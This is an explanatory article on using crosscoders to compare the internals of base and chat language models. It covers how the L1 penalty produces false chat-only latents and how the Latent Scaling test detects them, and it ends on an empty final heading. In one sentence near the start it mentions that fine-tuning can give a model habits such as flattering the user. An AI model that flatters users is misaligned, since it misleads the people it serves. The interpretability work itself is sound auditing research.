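# Crosscoder Architectures for Comparing Base and Chat Models

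## What a crosscoder is and how it labels a latent as chat-only

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internals of neural networks. Researchers train it on the activations of two language models at once to produce one dictionary of directions that describes both. The two are usually a base model and a chat model built from it, and researchers interpret the dictionary entries that seem specific to the chat model as what the chat training added. The number of such entries and the accuracy of this interpretation depend a good deal on the crosscoder's design.

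### Base models, chat models and their activations

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both occur in its training text. A chat model is the same network after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that teaches it to follow instructions, act as an assistant and refuse some requests. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model with openly available weights, comes in both forms, and much of the public work on crosscoders uses that pair.

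Model diffing means comparing two models by their internals. It is named after the "diff" that programmers read to see which lines of a program have changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was that a safety reviewer could study only what had changed since the last model. Fine-tuning suits this approach. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope because it takes far less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning is also when some unwanted habits, such as flattering the user, often enter a model.

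Both models are transformers, which pass every token of the input through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The vector's value at one token and one layer is called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector has 2,304 entries.

The entries of an activation are hard to interpret one by one. Researchers usually assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the activation at a token is roughly a sum of the directions for the concepts active there. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents the extra concepts by letting directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as only a few concepts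 are active on any one token. Because of this overlap, each entry of the vector helps represent many concepts.

### From a sparse autoencoder to a crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one direction for each number. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent (many papers write "feature"): latent $j$ has an activation value $f_j(x)$, which varies from token to token, and a decoder vector $d_j$, which stays fixed after training. The average number of latents active on a token is the L0. Training minimises

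$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\,\lVert d_j\rVert .$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up each latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. The length is included because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. The constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction quality and sparsity.

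Two SAE training runs rarely produce the same latents, even on the same data, so it is hard to match the dictionaries of SAEs trained separately on each model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training one dictionary for everything they wanted to compare. They designed the crosscoder mainly to compare layers of a single model, then used it to compare two models in the same way.

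For a base and a chat model the procedure runs as follows. The researcher feeds the same text to both models and records the activation at the same layer and the same token, which gives a pair, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder has one set of weights for each model. It adds up what it reads from the two activations and sets negative results to zero:

$$f_j=\text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\right).$$

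The result is a single activation value for the pair. A latent cannot be on for the chat model and off for the base model. What it does have is two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the crosscoder uses them to build two reconstructions from the same list of values:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

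The original loss adds the two errors and charges each latent for the summed lengths of its decoder vectors:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

If a latent's decoder vector has length (norm) 1.0 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model, then on a token where its activation is 3, the latent adds a vector of length 3 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.3 to the base reconstruction. The penalty is $\lambda \times 3 \times (1.0 + 0.1) = 3.3\lambda$.

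A crosscoder is very close to an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined into a single vector, which has 4,608 entries for Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues show that the encoder and the reconstructions are the same. The only real difference is the penalty. The SAE's penalty uses the length of the combined decoder vector, which for the example latent is $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.1^2}$, or about 1.005. Deleting the short base part would reduce that length by 0.005. Under the crosscoder's sum, the same deletion reduces the penalty by 0.1, twenty times as much, so training pushes short decoder vectors toward zero much more strongly.

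Lindsey and colleagues chose this penalty deliberately. They acknowledge that the combined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, and they recommend it to anyone not interested in layer-specific or model-specific latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by their Anthropic colleagues Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and others, reports that the combined length produces no exclusive latents. So the separate group of chat-only latents exists partly because of the penalty and partly because of the two models. The group may still be real, since a penalty that favours zeros may only zero out vectors that were already close to zero for good reason, but a zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Many later crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch.

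### The norm score and its cutoffs

Since the two models share each latent's activation value, any difference between them has to show up in the decoder vectors. If only the chat model represents a concept, a base decoder vector for it would only add error to the base reconstruction, so training should shrink that vector towards zero. If both models represent the concept, both vectors should keep a substantial norm. Researchers label a latent as exclusive to one model after training, by comparing the two norms, because the standard training procedure doesn't assign such labels.

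Minder and colleagues use a score that they call the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}+1\right).$$

The score is 0 when the chat vector has zero length, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 when the base vector has zero length. A latent is labeled base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. Latents with other scores get no label.

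The example latent, with a chat norm of 1.0 and a base norm of 0.1, scores ½ × (0.9 / 1.0 + 1) = 0.95 and so counts as chat-only. The cutoff of 0.9 admits any latent whose base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm, so a chat-only latent may still contribute visibly to the reconstruction of the base model. A latent counts as shared only if its shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as its longer one.

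Other researchers divide by the sum of the norms instead of the larger one, so the score is the chat model's share of the total. On this scale the example latent scores 1.0 / 1.1, or 0.91. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which compares models from different developers, uses this score, as does *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the sum but puts the base norm in the numerator, so a score near 1 marks a latent as specific to the base model.

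| Base norm as a fraction of chat norm | Relative norm difference (divides by the larger norm) | Chat share (divides by the sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4/5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1/5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1/10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1/19 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank latents in the same order, but the same cutoff allows different base norms on each. A cutoff of 0.9 allows a base norm up to a fifth of the chat norm on the first scale but only up to a ninth on the second. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05 on their relative-norm scale, which Jiralerspong and Bricken write as a share of the sum of the two norms. If the scale is defined that way, the weaker vector can be at most a nineteenth as long as the stronger. Two papers may therefore report different numbers of chat-only latents only because they set different limits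 on the base norm relative to the chat norm.

Activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B are longer on average than in the base version. Minder and colleagues found that this shifts their whole histogram to the right, so a latent that both models use equally can fall somewhat above 0.5. One remedy is to rescale each model's activations to the same average length before training.

### The first results, on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

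Lindsey and colleagues published the first such comparison in October 2024, in a research note that they asked readers to treat like results presented at a lab meeting. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative norms, the latents fell into three well-separated groups. The great majority had roughly equal norms in the two models. Each end of the plot had a much smaller peak of between four and five thousand latents, less than half a percent of the dictionary.

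They took the outer peaks to show what fine-tuning had changed. Latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model would represent concepts it had learned, and those exclusive to the base model would represent concepts it had lost. Some examples fit this reading. Several base-only latents responded to conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, including one for dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But by their own account they had cherry-picked the examples, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. That is odd if such distinct peaks really do pick out what a model learned from its chat training.

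In the large middle group of shared latents, almost all had two decoder vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the concept plays the same role in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were largely unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways. If so, a search for exclusive latents would miss part of what fine-tuning changed.

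Claude's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could check this work directly. Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the trained crosscoder. It had 16,384 latents, of which 81 were active per token on average, and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from conversations between people and chatbots. Its reconstructions captured about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the original activations with these reconstructions preserved about 95% of the models' predictive performance, on a scale where deleting the activations counts as 0%.

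The three groups appeared again, and most shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors, but the two model-specific groups were no longer equal in size. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, and did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup. Minder and colleagues later sorted the same crosscoder's latents using their own cutoffs and found 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared, with 1,369 falling between these groups. The choice of score may account for much of the difference between the two sets of counts. The analysis script in the replication's code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, divides by the sum of the norms, and fewer latents pass a given cutoff on that scale. By either count, more than nine in ten latents in this dictionary are not exclusive to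 one model.

Leaving Gemma's chat template out of the training data probably lowered the number of chat-only latents that Kissane and colleagues found in their replication. The template uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead, because the template often broke the base model. Using it for the chat model alone would have given the two models different tokens, so their activations would no longer have formed clean pairs. Kissane and colleagues suspected that some chat-specific latents fire mainly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues trained with the template and found many such latents. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may partly explain why the replication found fewer chat-only latents than they found with their own 73,728-latent crosscoder.

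Kissane and colleagues described a base-only latent that seemed to fire when the assistant begins to answer an instruction, and a chat-only latent that seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer begins. They suggested that fine-tuning may have to delete an outdated representation of the exchange and replace it with a new one. It is also possible that both models represent the start of the assistant's turn in much the same way, and that the crosscoder has stored one concept twice, once for each model. The decoder norms cannot distinguish between these explanations, because under both, each latent would have a long decoder vector for one model and a short one for the other.

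### Two ways for the label to go wrong

If the base model lacks a concept, training will shrink the latent's base decoder vector. The chat-only label relies on the converse, that a short base decoder vector means the base model lacks the concept. This inference can fail, producing false exclusivity, in which the crosscoder assigns a latent to one model although the other model represents it too. Minder and colleagues traced many such cases to the L1 penalty, which can erase a base decoder vector that would still help reconstruct the base model's activations, or split a shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent. A stricter cutoff doesn't filter out erased vectors, because their norm is zero and passes any cutoff.

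Even without the penalty, a base norm of zero would mean only that the dictionary does not use this latent to reconstruct the base model's activations. In the Gemma replication, the dictionary left more than a fifth of the variance in those activations unexplained, and a concept may well be represented in that unexplained part.

The opposite error is a missed change, where the crosscoder has no exclusive latent for a real effect of fine-tuning. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and a shared latent reduces both models' reconstruction errors at once, so Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that training favours shared latents. Kassem and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning makes missed changes more likely, because a rare and slight shift in the activations barely affects the loss even when it greatly changes the model's behaviour. If the chat model uses an old concept in a new way,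 there may also be no new direction for an exclusive latent to capture.

False exclusivity leads an auditor to credit fine-tuning with something the base model already had, but the auditor can check for this error by looking for the latent in the base model's activations. A missed change leaves no latent to examine, so to detect it researchers need other evidence of what fine-tuning did, such as a model into which they have trained a known change.

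## How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues traced two faults, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, to the L1 penalty. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the vector would still have improved the base reconstruction. In Latent Decoupling, other latents reconstruct the chat-only latent's concept for the base model, so the chat-only latent needs no base vector of its own. Both faults come from how the penalty combines the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors.

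### Why a sum of norms gives exact zeros

For a latent with a base norm of 3 and a chat norm of 4, the crosscoder's penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 per unit of activation, while that of an SAE on the two activations stacked into one vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5. What matters for exclusivity is how each charge changes as the base vector gets shorter. If $b$ is the base norm and $c$ the chat norm, the gradients are

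$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}(b+c)=1,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}\sqrt{b^2+c^2}=\frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2+c^2}}.$$

The sum of the norms has a constant gradient, so shortening the base vector by 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.01, however short the vector already is. With the stacked SAE, the same cut lowers the penalty less as the base vector shrinks. If the chat norm stays at 4, the gradient is 0.6 at a base norm of 3, about 0.07 at 0.3 and less than 0.01 at 0.03.

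But if the base model represents the concept even weakly, giving the base vector a little length reduces the reconstruction error. Under the stacked SAE's penalty, that first bit of length adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the vector settles at some length above zero. Under the crosscoder's sum, it adds as much as any other bit, so the vector stays at zero unless the error falls by more than the penalty rises. The stacked SAE can still delete a latent, but it then deletes both decoder vectors, so it creates no false difference between the models.

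### Complete Shrinkage

A one-dimensional example shows how much length the penalty removes. Suppose that a latent has an activation of 1 on some token, and that the concept it stands for contributes an amount $s$ to one model's activation, in the direction of the latent's decoder vector for that model. The crosscoder has to choose a length $d$ for this vector. With squared error and a penalty weight $m$, the cost is

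$$(s-d)^2+m\,d .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d=s-m/2$. If that number is negative, the best available length is zero:

$$d^{*}=\max\left(s-\tfrac{m}{2},\,0\right).$$

The penalty therefore shortens every decoder vector by the same amount, $m/2$, regardless of its ideal length. With $m=1$, a chat contribution of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a base contribution of 0.4 drops to zero. Keeping the base vector at its full length would remove a squared error of only 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty. A higher activation would not keep the base vector above zero, because the penalty applies to the product of activation and length, and a higher activation scales up the latent's contribution to both models.

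The table extends the example to other concepts, again with $m=1$. Each pair lists the chat value, then the base value.

| True contributions | Norms under the crosscoder's sum | Norms under the stacked SAE's penalty | Relative norm difference, true contributions | Relative norm difference, crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.65 and 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 0.4 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.51 and 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
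| 1 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.57 and 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.28 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The stacked SAE's penalty shortens both vectors in proportion, so the score still reflects the true contributions, but the crosscoder's sum pushes uneven latents towards the ends of the scale. A concept that the base model represents at half the chat model's strength should score 0.75 and get no label. The crosscoder gives it 1.00, the score for a concept the base model doesn't represent at all. A latent can reach the chat-only cutoff of 0.9 even if its base vector doesn't vanish. For example, when the true contributions are 1 for the chat model and 0.6 for the base model, the base vector still has a length of 0.1, and the latent scores 0.9.

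These numbers are only an illustration. Minder and colleagues used a penalty weight of about 0.04 for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have their own scale, and in a real dictionary many overlapping latents jointly reconstruct the activations. The example shows the direction of the bias but not how many latents it affects.

Researchers knew of this bias in ordinary SAEs before anyone built a crosscoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who proposed a modified SAE partly to avoid it, describe shrinkage as a systematic underestimation of latent activations. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), Wright and Sharkey derive a result similar to the one above, in which the SAE learns an activation that falls short of the true one by a constant amount and loses any feature weaker than that constant. In an SAE for a single model, this makes concepts look weaker than they are or removes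 them from the dictionary. In a crosscoder, the same bias can affect only one of the two models, which can make a concept they share look specific to the other.

The penalty can also erase chat vectors, which produces false base-only latents. In Gemma, however, it probably erases base vectors more often. The chat model's activations have larger norms on average, so a concept that both models use in the same way tends to contribute less in the base model, and the penalty erases the smaller contribution. This may be one reason why the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained has 3,176 chat-only latents and only 1,437 base-only ones.

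Shrinkage also weakens the evidence from the three separate peaks in the histogram of norms, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that the crosscoder had sorted concepts into shared and model-specific ones. If the penalty moves uneven latents to the ends, it can leave a gap in the histogram even where the true contributions run smoothly from shared to exclusive. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean split is an artefact of the loss. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues obtained three peaks from synthetic activations in which they had planted truly exclusive concepts, so one would expect three peaks with or without real exclusivity.

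Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' other observation, that the combined norm yields no exclusive latents, is harder to explain with the simple example. A concept with a base contribution of exactly zero should get a zero base vector under either penalty, so if chat training had added many such concepts, the combined norm should have revealed some of them. One explanation is that contributions of exactly zero are rare. Directions overlap in superposition, so even a new chat concept will usually correlate slightly with something in the base model's activations, and under the combined norm that correlation is enough to keep the base vector above zero. If so, the sum of norms produces exclusive latents by setting small base contributions to zero. This is useful when the contribution is an accidental correlation, but the sum of norms also removes contributions that are weaker versions of the same concept.

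### Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage leaves part of the base activation unexplained. With Latent Decoupling, the base reconstruction can be perfect and the chat-only label still wrong.

Minder and colleagues construct a minimal example. Take the latent with a base norm of 3 and a chat norm of 4, and let its activation be 2. It adds a vector of length 6 to the base reconstruction and one of length 8 to the chat reconstruction. Now replace it with two latents that fire on exactly the same tokens, each with an activation of 2. One keeps the base vector and has a chat vector of zero, and the other keeps the chat vector and has a base vector of zero. Both reconstructions stay the same, and so does the L1 cost:

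$$2\,(3+4)\;=\;2\,(3+0)+2\,(0+4)\;=\;14 .$$

The crosscoder's loss is the same for the shared latent and the pair, although a researcher would interpret the first as one concept common to both models and the second as one concept lost and another gained. The stacked SAE's penalty, by contrast, is 2 × 5 = 10 for the shared latent and 14 for the pair.

A remark by Lindsey and colleagues about comparing layers helps to explain the tie. They point out that a penalty on summed norms approximates a count of (latent, layer) combinations. For two models at one layer, it approximates a count of (latent, model) combinations instead. A shared latent that fires counts as two, one for each model, and so do two one-sided latents that fire together. A count of active latents would be 1 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair, but the L1 penalty doesn't measure that. Kassem and colleagues give shrinkage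 and decoupling as their reasons for replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which does limit the number of active latents.

An equal loss does not explain why training would arrive at the pair. The pair takes up two entries in a dictionary of limited size, while a single shared latent would leave one of them free to reconstruct something else. So the shared latent should have a slight advantage in this minimal example.

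The advantage reverses when the concept fires on partly different tokens in the two models. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active in both on some tokens, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on others. The most informative dictionary would have a separate latent for each case: one shared, one chat-only, and one base-only. But two latents are enough. A chat-only latent can fire wherever the concept is active in the chat model, and a base-only latent wherever it is active in the base model. The table gives the penalties for a direction of length 1 and an activation of 1.

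| Where the concept is active | Three latents: number active | Three latents: L1 cost | Two latents: number active | Two latents: L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two dictionaries again have the same reconstruction and L1 penalty on every token, but now the less informative one is smaller. It is also easier for the encoder to compute, because a latent that tracks the concept in the chat model needs only the chat activation, whereas a latent that fires only when the concept is active in both models must combine the two activations and stay inactive when only one is strong. Both differences favor the two-latent dictionary when the crosscoder is short of latents.

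The chat-only label on the resulting latent is partly right. Suppose the concept is also active in the base model on 90 of every 100 tokens where the latent fires. The label is then wrong for those 90 tokens and right for the other 10. If the overlap were 10 tokens instead, the label would be right for 90. The base vector has zero length in both cases, so the norm score is 1.00 either way and doesn't show how large the overlap is.

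Decoupling can also occur when several other latents, some of them shared, together represent the concept in the base model. The chat-only latent is then just as misleading, and it is harder to detect because no single base vector matches its direction.

### Twin latents in Gemma 2 2B

If the L1 penalty splits shared concepts in two, a trained crosscoder should contain pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with similar decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B by comparing the chat decoder vectors of chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

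Chance is not a plausible explanation for such matches, because two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The same crosscoder's shared latents are a more informative comparison, since 90% of them have base and chat decoder vectors with a similarity above 0.9. Merging a pair of twins into a single latent would give it two decoder vectors as well aligned as those of most shared latents.

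Twins with matching directions may still fire on different inputs. Minder and colleagues measured this with an activation divergence score. They took the inputs on which at least one twin fires strongly, above 0.7 of the maximum activation, and computed the fraction on which the other twin stays below 0.3. The score is near 0 when the two latents fire strongly on the same inputs and near 1 when they fire in separate contexts. About 60% of the pairs (some 65) fired mainly in different contexts.

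The other 40 or so pairs show strong evidence of false exclusivity. Their directions match and their activations largely overlap, much as in the minimal example, so a researcher would be wrong to attribute the chat-only latent in each pair to chat training.

The pairs that fire in different contexts are more ambiguous. The base-only twin uses the same direction to reconstruct the base model's activations, so the direction is not new. But chat training may have changed when the model uses the concept. Lindsey and colleagues note that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it activates on the same data, even if its direction changes. The same holds across models. When an old direction becomes active on new inputs, one shared latent cannot describe both models, so the crosscoder has to represent the difference with one-sided latents.

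Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a base model has a concept for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model has a similar concept that also responds to the human's prompt. To imitate this, they generated synthetic activations for two models from a shared pool of concepts and gave each concept a probability of being active in both models at once. Concepts with a low probability appeared as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, even though both models had every concept. They call the set-up a crude mock-up, and it shows only that a difference in when two models use a concept can produce exclusive latents. This effect may help explain why their comparisons of Claude models find nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model.

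A researcher can decide between the two readings of a pair by checking whether the base model's activation contains the shared direction on inputs where only the chat-only twin fires. If it does not, chat training has led the model to use an existing concept on new inputs. If it does, the base model uses the concept on those inputs too, and the dictionary either represents it with other latents or leaves it in the reconstruction error.

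The twins give little evidence of how common false exclusivity is. They cover at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or about 3%. Even if every base-only latent had its own chat-only twin, 1,739 chat-only latents would still have none. A search for twins also misses concepts that several latents reconstruct together for the base model, and it cannot detect Complete Shrinkage, because an erased vector has no direction to compare. To estimate how many chat-only labels are false, Minder and colleagues had to look for each latent directly in the base model's activations, using a test they call Latent Scaling.

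## Latent Scaling, a test of whether a latent is absent from the base model

Latent Scaling measures how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. It does not use the latent's base decoder vector, which the L1 penalty may have erased. The preprint of Minder, Dumas and colleagues' crosscoder paper, *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), describes the procedure, which draws on Wright and Sharkey's work on shrinkage in SAEs. Their workshop paper, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* (2025), presents it as a way to detect and filter out misclassified latents.

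### Finding the best multiplier

The test starts with a latent's chat decoder vector $d$ and its activation $f_i$ on each token $i$. Their product, $f_i d$, is what the latent adds to the chat reconstruction. The researcher chooses a target vector $y_i$ for each token, taken from one of the two models, and finds the single multiplier $\beta$ that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to the target over all tokens. That means minimising

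$$\sum_i\lVert \beta f_i d-y_i\rVert^2=\beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2-2\beta\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)+\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is a parabola in $\beta$. Its derivative is zero at

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

The multiplier is 1 if the target contains the latent's contribution at full strength and nothing else along $d$. It is 0 if, on the tokens where the latent fires, the target has nothing along $d$ or its components along $d$ cancel out. The calculation needs only one vector and a list of activations, so it also works for the latents of an ordinary SAE. Minder and colleagues computed the multipliers for Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens of web and chat text, which took about six hours per crosscoder on one H100 GPU.

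Suppose $d$ has length 1 and the latent fires on two tokens, with activations 1 and 2. The denominator is then 1² + 2² = 5. If the chat target's projections onto $d$ are 1 and 2, the chat multiplier is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 1. The table gives the base multiplier for four possible base targets. Because the chat multiplier is 1, the ratio of the base multiplier to the chat multiplier equals the base multiplier.

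| Base projection, first token | Base projection, second token | Base multiplier | Ratio, base over chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 / 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 / 5 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 / 5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 / 5 | 0.48 |

In the first two rows, the latent is a tenth and six tenths as strong in the base model as in the chat model, and the ratio matches both values. In the last two rows, the latent reaches six tenths of its chat-model strength on only one token. The ratio is four times as high when that token has the stronger activation, because each token is weighted by the square of its activation. The ratio may therefore be low even when the base model represents the concept, if it does so mainly on tokens where the latent activates weakly.

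### One target for each fault

Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while Latent Decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore run the test on both the error and the reconstruction for each model.

To detect shrinkage, they use the reconstruction error with latent $j$ left out. For model $m$, either base or chat, this is

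$$y_i^{\varepsilon,m}=h_i^{m}-\Big(\sum_{k\neq j}f_{k,i}\,d_k^{m}+b^{m}\Big).$$

The latent is left out of the chat reconstruction because it already accounts for its own part of the chat activation. If it were included, the chat error would contain little of that part, and the ratio's denominator would be near zero. With the latent left out, the chat multiplier should be close to 1. For the base model, the calculation is equivalent to replacing the latent's missing base decoder vector with its chat decoder vector, scaled to minimize the base error.

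The target for detecting decoupling is the whole reconstruction, $\hat{h}_i^{m}$. Dividing the base multiplier by the chat multiplier gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio:

$$\nu^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}},\qquad \nu^{r}=\frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}.$$

The division also corrects for the shortening of the chat vector. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the L1 penalty shrank chat and base contributions of 2 and 0.4 to decoder norms of 1.5 and 0. The error multipliers are 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 for the chat model and 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.27 for the base model, so the error ratio is 0.2, the same as the true ratio of the base contribution to the chat contribution.

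To illustrate decoupling, suppose the pair of latents replaced one shared latent whose base and chat vectors point the same way and have norms of 3 and 4. The base reconstruction is perfect, so the error ratio is 0 and does not detect the decoupling. The reconstruction ratio is 3/4.

The reconstruction ratio can also distinguish two cases that the norm score could not. When a concept is equally strong in both models, the ratio is 0.9 if other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model on 90% of the tokens where the chat-only latent fires, and 0.1 if they do so on only 10%.

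A latent that is new to the chat model should have an error ratio near zero, but its reconstruction ratio is usually higher because other latents interfere. Suppose the new latent contributes a vector of length 1, a shared latent active on the same tokens contributes one of length 10, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.06. The shared latent then adds 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 to both multipliers. The chat multiplier is therefore 1.6 and the base multiplier is 0.6, so the ratio is 0.375 even though the base model does not represent the new concept.

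Minder and colleagues therefore set a looser limit for reconstruction, calling a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In the two-token example, a ratio of 0.1 meets both limits, 0.6 meets neither, and 0.48 meets only the reconstruction limit.

### Results for L1 crosscoders

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B do not meet both limits. Their error ratios reach about 0.5, so for some latents the unexplained part of the base activation contains about half as much of the latent as the chat activation does. The base model plainly represents something along those directions, though the crosscoder has no base vector for them.

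To test for decoupling, Minder and colleagues compared the reconstruction ratios of chat-only latents with those of shared latents, whose ratios should be high. About 18% of the chat-only latents (about 570) fall within the central 95% of the shared latents' range, and 3.5% (about 110) fall within the central half. Their BatchTopK crosscoder shows no overlap of this kind.

Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder helps check whether these results come from one team's training setup. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% fall within the central 95% of the shared range and 1.1% within the central half. Its error ratios are even higher than those of Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. Some of the 265 chat-only latents are still clearly separate from the shared ones, so the faults do not explain the whole group.

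The 18% overlap is consistent with the finding that most chat-only latents fail, because it counts only latents that look like typical shared latents, and a latent can be well represented in the base model without reaching that range. The overlap also doesn't measure shrinkage. In a later comparison of several model pairs, Minder and colleagues count an exclusive label as false if the latent's Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6. The table gives their results for L1 crosscoders.

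| Models compared | Latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model by norm | Ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a version trained further on medical text | 246 | 235 (95.5%) |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) |

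The last two pairs differ by a narrower round of training, and almost every exclusive label on them is false. One likely reason is that such training adds few new concepts, while the L1 penalty still produces false labels. If so, the norm score is least reliable for comparisons where a reviewer would expect few changes.

In the Gemma results, latents that fire often tend to have higher error ratios in the L1 crosscoder, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Most latents that pass the test, with low values on both ratios, fire mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. That is a plausible place to find new representations, since chat training gives those tokens their role in a conversation.

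### How much a passing score proves

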